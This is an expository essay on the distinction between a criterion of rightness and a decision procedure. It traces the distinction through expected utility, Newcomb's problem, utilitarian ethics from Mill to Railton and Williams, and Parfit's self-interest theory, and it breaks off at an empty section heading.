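# Decision theory as criterion of rightness versus decision procedure

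## The standard for a right choice and the method for making one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. A decision theory can supply a standard that settles which choices are correct, or a method for making them. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) explains the difference with chess. Under the rules of chess, the winner is the player who first checkmates the opponent's king, but a player guided by that standard alone would play badly. Good players follow other guidelines, such as opening with the king's pawn, not bringing the queen out too early, and valuing a rook above a bishop. These guidelines aren't part of the definition of winning, and a player can ignore all of them and still win.

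MacAskill calls the standard a criterion of rightness and the method a decision procedure. Decision theorists share these terms with moral philosophers, who first needed them for utilitarianism. A criterion of rightness states what makes a choice correct, whether or not anyone uses it to choose. A decision procedure is the process or algorithm an agent actually uses to choose.

The chess illustration is inexact in one respect, because checkmate settles the result of a whole game, whereas a criterion of rightness in decision theory applies to each choice. Chess also has a standard for single moves, by which a move is correct if it preserves the best result the player could force against perfect replies. Nobody can apply this standard directly in an ordinary middlegame position, because there are too many continuations to check, but it still separates good moves from blunders.

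One criterion is compatible with many procedures. Three chess players may each win by checkmate, one by memorising openings, another by calculating ten moves deep, and a third by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism makes a similar point about investing. How good a stock investment is depends on its total return, yet the best way to choose investments may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about the returns of particular companies. A procedure can also satisfy the criterion without mentioning it. MacAskill notes that someone could in principle act rightly by the utilitarian standard in every decision without ever having heard of utilitarianism.

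The criterion is still useful even if people don't consult it for each choice. An investor, for example, needs the notion of total return to find out whether buying an index fund was a sensible policy, and to drop the policy if it was not.

### Expected utility

The criterion from which most decision theorists start is expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, for an option A,

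EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses A. The right option is the one with the highest expected utility, or any of the highest if several tie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a small example. A walker has to decide whether to bring an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and being dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Then

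EU(take it) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave it) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

and the walker should take the umbrella. The sizes of the numbers matter here, and not just their order. Suppose the walker cares less about the differences at the bottom of the scale, so that wet is worth 2, dry with the umbrella 4, and dry without it 8. The ranking of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it.

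Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, treats expected utility maximization as a way of assessing the choices that decision procedures produce, not as a procedure in which the agent lists the outcomes, estimates the probabilities, multiplies and adds. On his account, rational agents choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, and they may not even have the concept. A walker who grabs an umbrella out of habit whenever the sky is grey has chosen correctly on a day with the first set of numbers.

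Calculating can also lose more utility than it gains. Suppose estimating the probabilities takes so long that it spoils part of the walk and lowers the walker's utility by 2. A walker who calculates will take the umbrella, which is the right choice, and end up with 5 − 2 = 3. A walker who never carries an umbrella, without thinking about it, makes the wrong choice but still expects 4. One who always carries an umbrella, also without thinking, expects 5. So a method that reliably finds the right option can leave its user worse off than one that reliably misses it, once the utility lost by using the method is counted.

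### Newcomb's problem

The formula's phrase "the probability of an outcome if the agent chooses A" has more than one reasonable interpretation. In the umbrella case they all give the same answer, because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is a sign of it. Decision theorists disagree about cases in which an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that the right act is the one whose performance would be evidence of the best results. Its adherents read the probability as an ordinary conditional probability, meaning how likely the outcome is given that the agent has chosen A. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the right act is the one expected to cause the best results. Its adherents count only the difference the act itself would make and hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence.

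The standard case for distinguishing causal from evidential decision theory is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published and named after the physicist who devised it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a third theory, on which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of the function that its decision computes. The paper describes the problem as follows. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she forecast one-boxing. She has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

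| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utility. An evidential decision theorist reasons that one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box and two-boxing strong evidence of an empty one. With a 99% accurate predictor,

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

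so the right act is to take one box. The predictor does not have to be anything like this good. With these prizes one-boxing has the higher evidential value as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

A causal decision theorist starts from the fact that the opaque box is already full or already empty. Call the probability that it is full p. Since the choice cannot influence the contents, p is the same whichever act the agent is considering:

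EU(one box) = p × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. There is no need to estimate p at all.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes what each side finds obvious. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while most of those who took both left with a thousand, so it seems perverse for someone who wants money to take both. Two-boxers imagine a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, because doing so adds a thousand either way. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend without having to ask. Two-boxers compare the one-boxers' record to the fact that people who fly business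 class are richer than people who fly economy, which is no reason to expect that buying a business-class ticket will make anyone rich. On their view, the one-boxers did well because someone had set a million dollars in front of them. Schwarz reports that philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years with no consensus in sight.

Nobody has met such a predictor, but the same structure can arise without one. Schwarz describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two suspects must separately decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose a suspect is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice. Her expected sentence conditional on staying silent is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, and conditional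 on confessing it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. An evidential decision theorist who cares only about her own sentence therefore stays silent. A causal decision theorist with the same concern confesses, because confessing shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

### Three questions

Most philosophers use "EDT" and "CDT" as names for criteria of rightness, but this is not clear from the formulas alone. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that one can read the evidential formula as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice on how to imagine the results of an act, or as an algorithm that a person or machine could carry out step by step. This ambiguity makes it easy to confuse three questions: which act is right, which procedure is best to have, and which procedure a limited agent can run.

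Newcomb's problem separates the question of which act is right from the question of which procedure to adopt. Suppose the agent hears of the problem a week before the predictor studies her, and can use that week to train herself to take one box. The training would influence the prediction, and so the contents of the opaque box. Even on causal decision theory, then, the disposition to one-box is worth about $990,000 and the disposition to two-box about $11,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* accordingly allows a causal decision theorist to hold both that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and that one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. An evidential decision theorist agrees about the training but disagrees about the act. But an agent who first learns of the problem after the predictor has studied her can no longer influence the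 prediction by changing her character.

The remark that one-boxers end up rich is clearly relevant to which disposition pays better. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether it is also relevant to which act is right once the boxes are closed, so repeating it does not advance the dispute.

Which procedures an agent can carry out is a further question. Newcomb's problem has only two acts and two states, so anyone can do the arithmetic, but ordinary decisions involve far more of both. MacAskill writes that he is glad he follows neither EDT nor CDT from moment to moment, because his brain could not handle the calculations. Considering every possible action and every state of the world to which he gives some credence would take him years. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise concede that their own equations are intractable for a realistic model of the world. Such agents have to choose among procedures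 that fit their time and hardware. The economist Herbert Simon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, described this limit as "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms".

Chess illustrates the difference between the standard for a right move, the ideal method for finding one, and the method a person can use. A move is right if it preserves the best result the player can force. If thinking took no time, the best method would be to search every continuation to the end of the game. A human player can only do a shallow search and use some rules of thumb, which will sometimes lead her to the wrong move. She has then made a mistake by the standard for moves, though she may have had no better method available.

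A theory can also be self-effacing, meaning that by its own standard, agents would do better not to hold it or not to reason by it. Causal decision theory is self-effacing for the agent with a week to prepare for Newcomb's problem, because her training has the best causal results if she has stopped reasoning about the boxes as a causal decision theorist by the time the predictor studies her.

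## How ethics came to separate the two, 1861 to 2000

Long before decision theorists, utilitarians had a standard that nobody could apply. Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right when nothing else the agent could have done would have led to more well-being overall. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, stresses that "overall" covers the well-being of every creature that has any, everywhere and at every later time. Plato's dialogues still please some students and annoy others, so the moral value of his writing them more than two thousand years ago is not yet final. No one can work out this total before acting, and critics concluded that utilitarians were asking for the impossible.

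### Mill and Sidgwick

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), answered the objection that people have no time, before acting, to weigh an act's effects on the general happiness. He replied that Christians do not read through both Testaments before each decision either, and that humanity has had its whole past to learn what kinds of act do harm, so a man tempted to steal or kill does not have to start investigating whether theft and murder make people unhappy. Mill called the rules drawn from this experience secondary principles, and held that utilitarians need them as much as anyone else does. He compared them to the Nautical Almanack, a book of tables that gives the positions of the sun, moon and stars. Navigation rests on astronomy, but sailors do not have to work out the Almanack during a voyage, because they "go to sea with it ready calculated".

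Mill thought that people can and should keep correcting moral rules by the principle of utility, as astronomers correct the almanac. But the almanac gives a sailor the answer he would have reached by doing the sums himself, whereas a rule such as "keep your promises" will sometimes pick out an act that does less good than some alternative. Mill held that people should appeal to the principle of utility directly only when secondary principles conflict. This settles what an agent should consult, but leaves open whether keeping a promise was right when breaking it would have done more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* reports a continuing controversy over whether Mill judged acts by rules.

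Mill also answered the objection that it is too much to ask everyone always to act for the sake of society. He wrote that the objectors confused the rule of action with its motive. In his view, people do ninety-nine hundredths of their actions from motives other than duty, and those actions are none the worse for it as long as the rule of duty does not condemn them. Someone who rescues a drowning man does right even if he hopes for a reward.

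Henry Sidgwick took this further in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. The almanac is a remedy for lack of time, but Sidgwick's point would apply even to people with unlimited time. He wrote that the end which supplies "the criterion of rightness" need not be the end at which people consciously aim. If experience shows that people bring about more happiness when they often act from motives other than universal benevolence (an equal concern for everyone's happiness), then utilitarians should prefer those other motives. Parental love is an example. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that children need somebody who takes a special and lasting interest in them, so the world would be more miserable if parents gave that up to help whoever would benefit most. Sidgwick's claim depends on what human beings are like, and universal benevolence might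 be the best motive for creatures with different affections.

### Bales's argument

Hooker explains more fully than Mill why calculating goes badly. To work out expected values, a person has to know her options, what each might lead to, how good or bad each result would be, and how likely it is. Finding this out may not be worth the time and effort, as with the walker whose calculations about the umbrella spoiled part of the walk. People also underestimate the harm they do to others when they stand to gain by it, and everybody knows this. If everybody calculated, nobody could trust others not to steal or lie whenever they had talked themselves into it, and people would spend a good deal of effort protecting themselves.

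Some critics took problems like these to refute utilitarianism, while others relied on paradoxes. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson imagined a society whose members all apply the utilitarian standard correctly and know this about each other. A promise would give its hearer no new reason to expect anything, because the speaker would do whatever seemed best when the time came, whether or not they had promised. The society would lose the benefits of promising, and so would do worse by its own standard than a society of ordinary promise-keepers.

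R. Eugene Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that both sorts of argument fail for the same reason, which is that the critics had not kept two things sharply enough apart. He called them accounts of right-making characteristics, which state what it is about right acts that makes them right, and decision-making procedures. With the distinction in hand, the critics' reasoning comes out like this:

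1. People cannot reliably work out which act would produce the most well-being, or they produce less of it when they try.
2. So act utilitarianism is a bad decision-making procedure.
3. So act utilitarianism is false.

A utilitarian can accept the first two lines. The third follows only if a true account of what makes acts right must also be a good procedure for choosing them, and the critics would have to show this. Hodgson's society fares badly because of how its members make decisions, which is compatible with the view that their choices are wrong because the society fares badly. Hooker credits Bales for the term "criterion of moral rightness", which is now the usual name for an account of right-making characteristics.

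Bales answered an objection to utilitarianism, but his answer is not a reason to accept the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the utilitarian standard to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers don't calculate forces when they plan a shot. The comparison shows that a principle can apply to what people do without entering their thoughts. It doesn't help to settle whether it is fair to judge people by a standard that they have good reason not to use, because people often break the utilitarian standard, whereas no golfer can break the laws of physics.

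### Hare's two levels and Railton's Juan

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare addressed how people should decide what to do if not by calculation. He argued that moral thought takes place on two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature, and they feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they look at a case in all its detail and weigh the preferences of everyone affected. People use critical thinking to select the principles they will rely on at the intuitive level and to settle cases where those principles conflict.

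Hare described two imaginary extremes. An "archangel" with complete knowledge, unlimited powers of thought and no bias in his own favour would need no principles and could think critically about every act. A "prole" who lacked all of these would have to live by intuitive principles that others chose for him. Real people are a mixture of the two. How far a person should trust her own critical thinking depends on how closely she resembles the archangel at that moment, and she does not resemble him much when she is frightened or hurried, or stands to gain.

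Eggleston contrasts these principles with guidelines for finding the best option, such as those of a shopper who judges which tomato is tastiest by colour and firmness. The shopper should drop her guidelines as soon as she learns that a pale tomato tastes better. A person with the conscience that utilitarians have reason to want feels guilty at the thought of breaking a promise, even when she is convinced that breaking it would do more good. Her commitment makes her trustworthy, but it will sometimes lead her to act wrongly by the utilitarian standard.

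Peter Railton's "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) examined how consequentialist thinking affects personal relationships. Consequentialism is the family of views, including utilitarianism, on which rightness depends on results. Railton described a husband, John, whose friend praises him for taking such good care of his wife. John replies that he knows her needs better than anyone else does, so he is well placed to do good by looking after her. His wife might well be hurt to hear this. Railton agreed that something is missing in John but denied that a consequentialist has to be like him.

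Peter Railton distinguished subjective consequentialism, on which an agent should try to work out which available act would do the most good and then do it, from objective consequentialism, on which the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to living well by the objective standard but not to any particular way of making decisions. Railton's example is Juan, who has a commuting marriage with Linda. When a friend remarks on how well he treats her, Juan says that he loves her. He also thinks the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible. The standard therefore limits what he does, even though he does not have it in mind when he buys her a present.

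Juan and Linda normally see each other every other week. One week Linda sounds low, and Juan decides to make an extra trip. If he gave the fare to Oxfam instead, it would pay for a good part of a well in a drought-stricken village. Suppose this would do more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness and any harm to the marriage. Then the trip is wrong by the objective standard. Railton held that Juan may nonetheless have the character he ought to have, because if he were someone who could coolly stay home that week, he would be less devoted generally and might well do less good over his life.

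Causal decision theorists take much the same view of an agent who trains herself to take one box before the predictor studies her, since they too think that the best disposition leads to a wrong act. But Juan's devotion loses some good on this one occasion and makes up for it on others, whereas in Newcomb's problem there need be no other occasions, because the predictor rewards the agent for being disposed to perform the act that causal decision theorists call wrong. Railton gave another example that is closer to Newcomb's problem, in which an all-knowing demon punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people do not adopt the morality of Immanuel Kant, who rejected judging acts by their results. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton did not think that the case refuted consequentialism, because they would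 have this reason only on the assumption that consequentialism is true.

### Is a standard that nobody uses still doing its job?

Many philosophers feel that a moral theory that can't guide people has failed at its one purpose. The usual reply is that people can still use the criterion to choose and revise their procedures, as the investor uses total return. But choosing a procedure by its results also requires a calculation, apparently a larger one, since a lifelong habit has more effects than a single act. Mill's reply helps here, because people have seen what usually happens when promises are broken and can judge the habit on that record, even though nobody has yet seen the results of breaking this particular promise.

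The record covers only effects that somebody could trace. Eggleston repeats the literature's example of Hitler's ancestors, who could not have known that having children would help to bring about the Holocaust. No experience of earlier births would have warned them. Utilitarians therefore have to assume that such remote effects are about as likely to be good as bad whichever procedure people adopt, so that they don't affect which procedure is better. If that assumption is false, finding the right procedure is as hard as finding the right act, and the reply achieves little. Some philosophers also conclude that a theory of right action has to be usable by the people it applies to, which a utilitarian who adopts Bales's defence must deny.

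The separation also leaves act utilitarianism's verdicts on acts unchanged. W. D. Ross imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and that breaking it to help somebody else would produce 1,001. He thought it obvious that such a small difference could not justify breaking the promise. Hare and Railton can explain why people should become the sort who would keep it, but by their criterion keeping it is still wrong. Eggleston notes, among the criticisms of the view, that this gives no reason to reconsider to anyone who rejects act utilitarianism because of that verdict.

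### Williams and the secret morality

Sidgwick had drawn a conclusion from this idea that embarrassed later utilitarians. If people do more good when they don't think as utilitarians, then it may be right for a utilitarian to recommend in private what it would be wrong to advocate in public, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. Sidgwick added that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly quiet, and that a utilitarian might reasonably wish "that the vulgar should keep aloof from his system as a whole". He thought that secret exceptions to a rule would rarely do good, and that these complications would disappear among enlightened utilitarians.

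Bernard Williams used the name "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor, for the view that a small elite should know the true standard and manage a population that lives by something else. He also argued that nobody should believe in utilitarianism. If it is true, and some plausible facts about human psychology hold, then it is better that people not believe it. If it is false, it is certainly better that they not believe it. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) points out that "better" changes its meaning between the two cases. In the first it means that disbelief has better results, and in the second that people should avoid false beliefs. Derek Parfit made the same distinction in 1984, between the theory that people ought morally to try to believe and the theory that is true.

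Williams's complaint can also be stated as a requirement on moral theories, which philosophers call the publicity condition. Eggleston distinguishes three versions. The weakest rules out any theory that could ever require everyone not to accept it. A stronger one rules out any theory that could ever require even one person not to accept it. The strongest, which he finds in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, requires that everyone ought to accept the theory and publicly acknowledge it to one another.

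He rejects all three. He agrees with Railton that the condition begs the question, because it exempts acts of adopting or spreading a moral theory from assessment by their results, and whether to assess acts by their results is the point in dispute. He also argues that hardly any theory could meet the condition. Suppose a theory requires people to prevent a disaster when they can do so with little sacrifice, and the only way to prevent some disaster would also cause everybody to stop accepting the theory. The theory still requires the agent to prevent the disaster, so it fails even the weakest version of the condition, as does most people's common-sense morality.

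This seems right about the condition as Eggleston states it, but he concedes that such situations are unlikely to arise, whereas utilitarians say that their theory is a poor guide in everyday life. A critic could require only that people can openly accept a theory under normal conditions, and the disaster case would not count against that requirement. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) go further and defend Sidgwick's conclusion itself, while allowing that people may feel disapproval of some of what consequentialism implies.

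A utilitarian can separate criterion from procedure without keeping anything secret, though. Anyone can buy the Nautical Almanack, and its users know that it rests on astronomy. Hare's two levels are both levels of one person's thinking, and she can know why she holds her principles. Secrecy is needed only if knowing the criterion would spoil the procedure, for example because a person who knows that she has her scruples for their good effects will drop them when they become inconvenient. Williams thought that something like this was true even within one person, since nobody with real loyalties regards them as devices for producing well-being. Railton offers Juan as an answer to that worry. Whether there are many people like Juan is an empirical question, which philosophers on both sides have mostly answered without gathering evidence.

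### Acts, motives and rules

Hooker tests the separation on a smaller case. An employee left work early yesterday, and her boss asks her about it. Nobody saw her leave, and the truth would only annoy the boss and cause friction, so lying has higher expected value. But the procedure that does the most good overall includes a firm rule against lying except to prevent disasters, so she tells the truth. Under the act-consequentialist criterion, she acted wrongly by following the procedure that act-consequentialists recommend.

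Two essays in the collection *Morality, Rules, and Consequences* (2000) helped generalize the view that this is not paradoxical. Shelly Kagan's discussed the kinds of thing a theory assesses, which he called evaluative focal points. Consequentialists had usually taken acts as their focal point and treated everything else as secondary, but Kagan argued that they can assess rules, motives or institutions by results just as directly. In the other essay, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the name global consequentialism to the view that the right thing of any kind is the best one of that kind. On this view the employee has the right procedure and does the wrong act, and the two judgments are compatible, just as a good restaurant can serve a bad dish. But she could not have had both the right procedure and the right act on that occasion, and a global consequentialist has no further verdict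 on which she should have given up.

Not all act-consequentialists are global consequentialists. Hooker compares a procedure that leads to 990 of the best possible acts and 10 disastrous ones with another that leads to 1,000 acts, each slightly worse than the best. Suppose a slightly worse act falls short of the best by one unit of good and a disastrous act by 500. The first procedure then loses 5,000 units and the second 1,000. An act-consequentialist who wants as many right acts as possible will pick the first, while a global consequentialist will pick the second, even though every act it leads to is wrong.

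Hooker prefers to assess acts indirectly, by the results of something other than the acts themselves. Under his rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose widespread internalization would have the greatest expected value. The code is assessed directly, by its own results, and it determines whether an act is right. The employee who told the truth therefore acted rightly, and the decision procedure and the criterion of rightness now agree in her case.

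Hooker's main reason for the change concerns blame. Act-consequentialists usually hold that people should blame someone exactly when doing so would do the most good, so it could be right to blame a person who used the recommended procedure and did the right act. Hooker grants that this is consistent but finds it extremely counterintuitive. Act-consequentialists answer that his own position is incoherent, since a theory based on the value of good results should not forbid the act with the best ones. He replies that his argument starts from the claim that rule-consequentialism fits people's considered moral convictions better than other theories do and supplies an impartial principle behind them, not from a commitment to maximizing the good. His argument therefore gives little reason to accept rule-consequentialism to a reader who does not share those convictions.

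Decision theorists face the same choice of focal point in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist who recommends training oneself to one-box, but still calls two-boxing right, assesses both dispositions and acts directly. MacAskill later called this kind of view global CDT in his critique of functional decision theory. A theorist who instead assessed acts indirectly, by the disposition it would have been best to have, would call one-boxing right even after the boxes are closed.

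## Parfit and Gauthier on theories that tell us not to follow them, 1984 to 1986

In the mid-1980s, consequentialists were asking whether morality should assess acts by their own results or by the dispositions they come from. Two philosophers asked the same question about rationality. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), assessed acts by their own results, while David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), assessed them by the dispositions behind them. They agreed about nearly everything else relevant to the question, so we can identify exactly where they disagreed.

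Parfit's main example was what he called the self-interest theory. According to this theory, each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his life go as well as possible for himself. Parfit left open whether a good life consists in happiness, getting what one wants, or having certain goods such as knowledge and liberty. The theory implies that people act irrationally whenever they do something they expect to make their own lives go worse. In risky cases, the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit to the agent, so the theory is a form of expected utility maximization in which utility measures how well the agent's life goes. The theory does not require selfishness in the ordinary sense, because a person who loves her family is better off when they are.

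### Four kinds of self-defeat

Critics had long said that pursuing self-interest is self-defeating. Parfit thought this could mean several things, only some of which would count against a theory. He distinguished the effects of successfully following a theory from the effects of trying to achieve its aims, and the case of one person from the case of a group.

| | One person | Several people |
|---|---|---|
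| **Directly self-defeating** | If he successfully follows the theory, he is certain to achieve its aims worse than if he had not. | If all rather than none successfully follow the theory, the aims it gives each of them are certain to be worse achieved. |
| **Indirectly self-defeating** | If he tries to achieve the theory's aims, he achieves them worse on the whole. | If they try to achieve the theory's aims, they achieve them worse. |

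The self-interest theory cannot be directly self-defeating for one person. Following it successfully means doing whichever possible act is best for oneself, and someone whose acts make his life go as well as possible must have been doing that all along. A theory that gives a person different aims at different times can be directly self-defeating, as Parfit illustrated with his own untidiness. At each moment he best achieved his present aims by wasting no energy on tidying up, but the resulting mess made him achieve less at every later moment.

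For groups, the self-interest theory is often directly self-defeating. In Parfit's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both follow the theory and confess, they serve ten years each instead of the two years each they would serve if both stayed silent.

Parfit denied that this refutes the theory. It is a theory about what is rational for an individual, and each suspect who confesses does get a shorter sentence than he would have got by staying silent. The theory would be a bad code for the two to adopt together, and if they were voting on what schools should teach, the theory would imply that they should vote against teaching it. Parfit was more critical of common-sense morality, which requires parents to put their own children first. Suppose each of two parents can either save his own child from some harm or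 save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm, and Parfit thought this gave us reason to revise our morality. Fullhart (2023) argues in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that direct self-defeat is never by itself a reason to reject a theory.

Indirect self-defeat raises the question of how a criterion of rightness relates to a decision procedure. Some cases are uninteresting, such as a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it, often misjudges, and does badly only because he is incompetent at pursuing his interests. Parfit was interested in people who make no such mistakes and still do worse. He called someone "never self-denying" if he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and argued that this disposition is bad for most people during most of their lives.

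Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write the best books she can. This devotion makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses, and she is depressed for a while afterwards. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do so only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her and she would be less happy than she is now. So if happiness is what makes her life go well, Kate is better off with a desire that sometimes leads her to act against her own interests.

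### The stranded driver

Parfit's other example doesn't depend on any assumption about what makes people happy. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he knows this about himself. He therefore knows that once he is home he won't pay, because paying would be worse for him. The stranger can tell, and she leaves him there for the night.

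Suppose getting home is worth $1,000 to him and the reward is $100. A trustworthy man in his place gets home, pays, and is $900 better off, while the man who is never self-denying ends up with nothing. Yet he has made no mistake by the self-interest theory's standard, since he never had the option of riding home and paying. He could only make a promise the stranger would not believe or make none.

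Parfit argued that the man could not simply decide to pay, even though the decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man can decide to pay, he is no longer someone who is never self-denying.

Decision theorists now call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. It resembles Newcomb's problem, with the stranger as the predictor, but in the usual form of Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor has done, whereas the driver can see that he is home when he is asked to pay. Refusing at that point neither causes him to be left in the desert nor gives him any evidence that he was. An evidential decision theorist who cares only about his own money therefore refuses to pay, just as a causal decision theorist does, and the stranger, predicting this, drives past both of them. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*,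 makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees what is in the boxes before choosing, and followers of both theories tend to end up poor.

Parfit argued that the self-interest theory does not condemn itself here, because it does not imply that the man should be never self-denying. The theory classes that disposition as supremely rational, but the aim it gives him is a good life, and being rational is not a further aim. If he can make himself trustworthy, the theory implies that he should. Parfit compared the theory to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the advice is not to blame.

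### Self-effacement

The man may be unable to become trustworthy while he still believes the self-interest theory, because he cannot bring himself to do what he thinks irrational. In that case, the theory implies that he should change his beliefs too. Parfit supposed that the man might hire a hypnotist to convince him that keeping a promise is rational even when it is worse for him. The hypnotist would also have to make him forget the treatment, since people can't keep believing something if they remember that they acquired the belief only because it was useful.

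If everybody were in this position, the self-interest theory would be self-effacing, and those who followed it would see to it that nobody believed it. Parfit argued that it could still be true, because whether a theory of rationality is correct depends on what people have reason to do, not on how many people ought to believe it. The self-interest theory is also a theory about action, and it implies that a person should acquire a false belief when that would make his life go better. Parfit admitted that the truth about rationality would then be "depressingly convoluted", but he saw no reason to assume that it must be simple.

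He supported this with an imagined case in which Satan knows which theory of rationality is best and makes anyone who believes it do badly by its standard. People would be better off not believing the theory, but Satan's interference does not change which theory is best. So a belief's bad effects do not show that it is false.

Parfit was more cautious about morality. A self-effacing moral theory can be true if moral truths hold independently of us, but if societies construct morality, there is a case for Rawls's publicity condition, which no self-effacing theory meets. Parfit left that dispute open. He did not consider whether people might also construct rationality, and a reader who thinks they do will find the Satan argument less convincing.

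Parfit also thought that complete self-effacement would be dangerous in practice. Suppose consequentialists all hypnotized themselves into believing a more useful morality, and the world then changed so that the new morality made a nuclear war more likely. They would not remember why they had adopted it, so they would not think to revise it. He suggested that a few people should go on believing the original theory and keep the evidence.

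### Rational irrationality

So far Parfit had defended the self-interest theory against the charge that it refutes itself. Another argument uses the same cases to support a different theory. If it is rational for the driver to make himself believe that he should keep his promises even when doing so is worse for him, perhaps this shows that keeping them is rational. Parfit traced the claim that people benefit from being trustworthy to a 1975 article by Gauthier.

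Parfit objected that the self-interest theory contradicts the belief that it is rational to keep costly promises. If the theory is true, the belief is false. If the theory is false, its recommending the belief is no evidence that the belief is true, just as a false theory that told us to believe the moon is blue would be no evidence that it is.

Parfit also offered counterexamples. In the best known, based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, an armed robber breaks into a house and orders the owner to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber says he will start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes, and the police are at least fifteen minutes away. Handing over the gold would be a mistake, because the robber would then have reason to kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car, but ignoring the threat would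 also be a mistake, because he might kill one child to prove he meant it.

The owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to go on. Threats no longer work on the owner, and he is less likely to write down the robber's license plate number, so the robber's best course is to run.

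Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory. What the owner did under its influence was irrational, but he had good reason to stay in that state until the robber left. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". The case refutes the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to acquire it and irrational to get rid of it. Kate can therefore say that working herself to exhaustion is irrational, but that doing so does not make her an irrational person.

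A defender of the principle can complain that the drug destroys the owner's ability to choose for reasons, whereas a trustworthy person keeps that ability. Parfit had a second case that avoids this complaint. Two people who cannot deceive each other share an island. One has a bomb that could destroy it, and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. By threatening to set off the bomb, he forces the other to work as his slave. The slave's best escape is to become someone who always ignores threats and believes that ignoring them is rational, because then the other man gains nothing by threatening him. He makes the change and goes free. One day the other man forgets this, and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and both die.

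Parfit held that this refusal is irrational even though it comes from a belief that was rational to acquire. It is hard to disagree, since the former slave gives up his life for a coconut. One might reply that the belief no longer serves his interests once the threat has been made, so on the self-interest theory he should now drop it. Parfit answered that the same is true of the man from the desert. Once he is home, he would be better off without his trustworthiness unless his reputation matters. So if the reply explains why the refusal is irrational, it also removes the reason for calling the payment rational.

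### Constrained maximization

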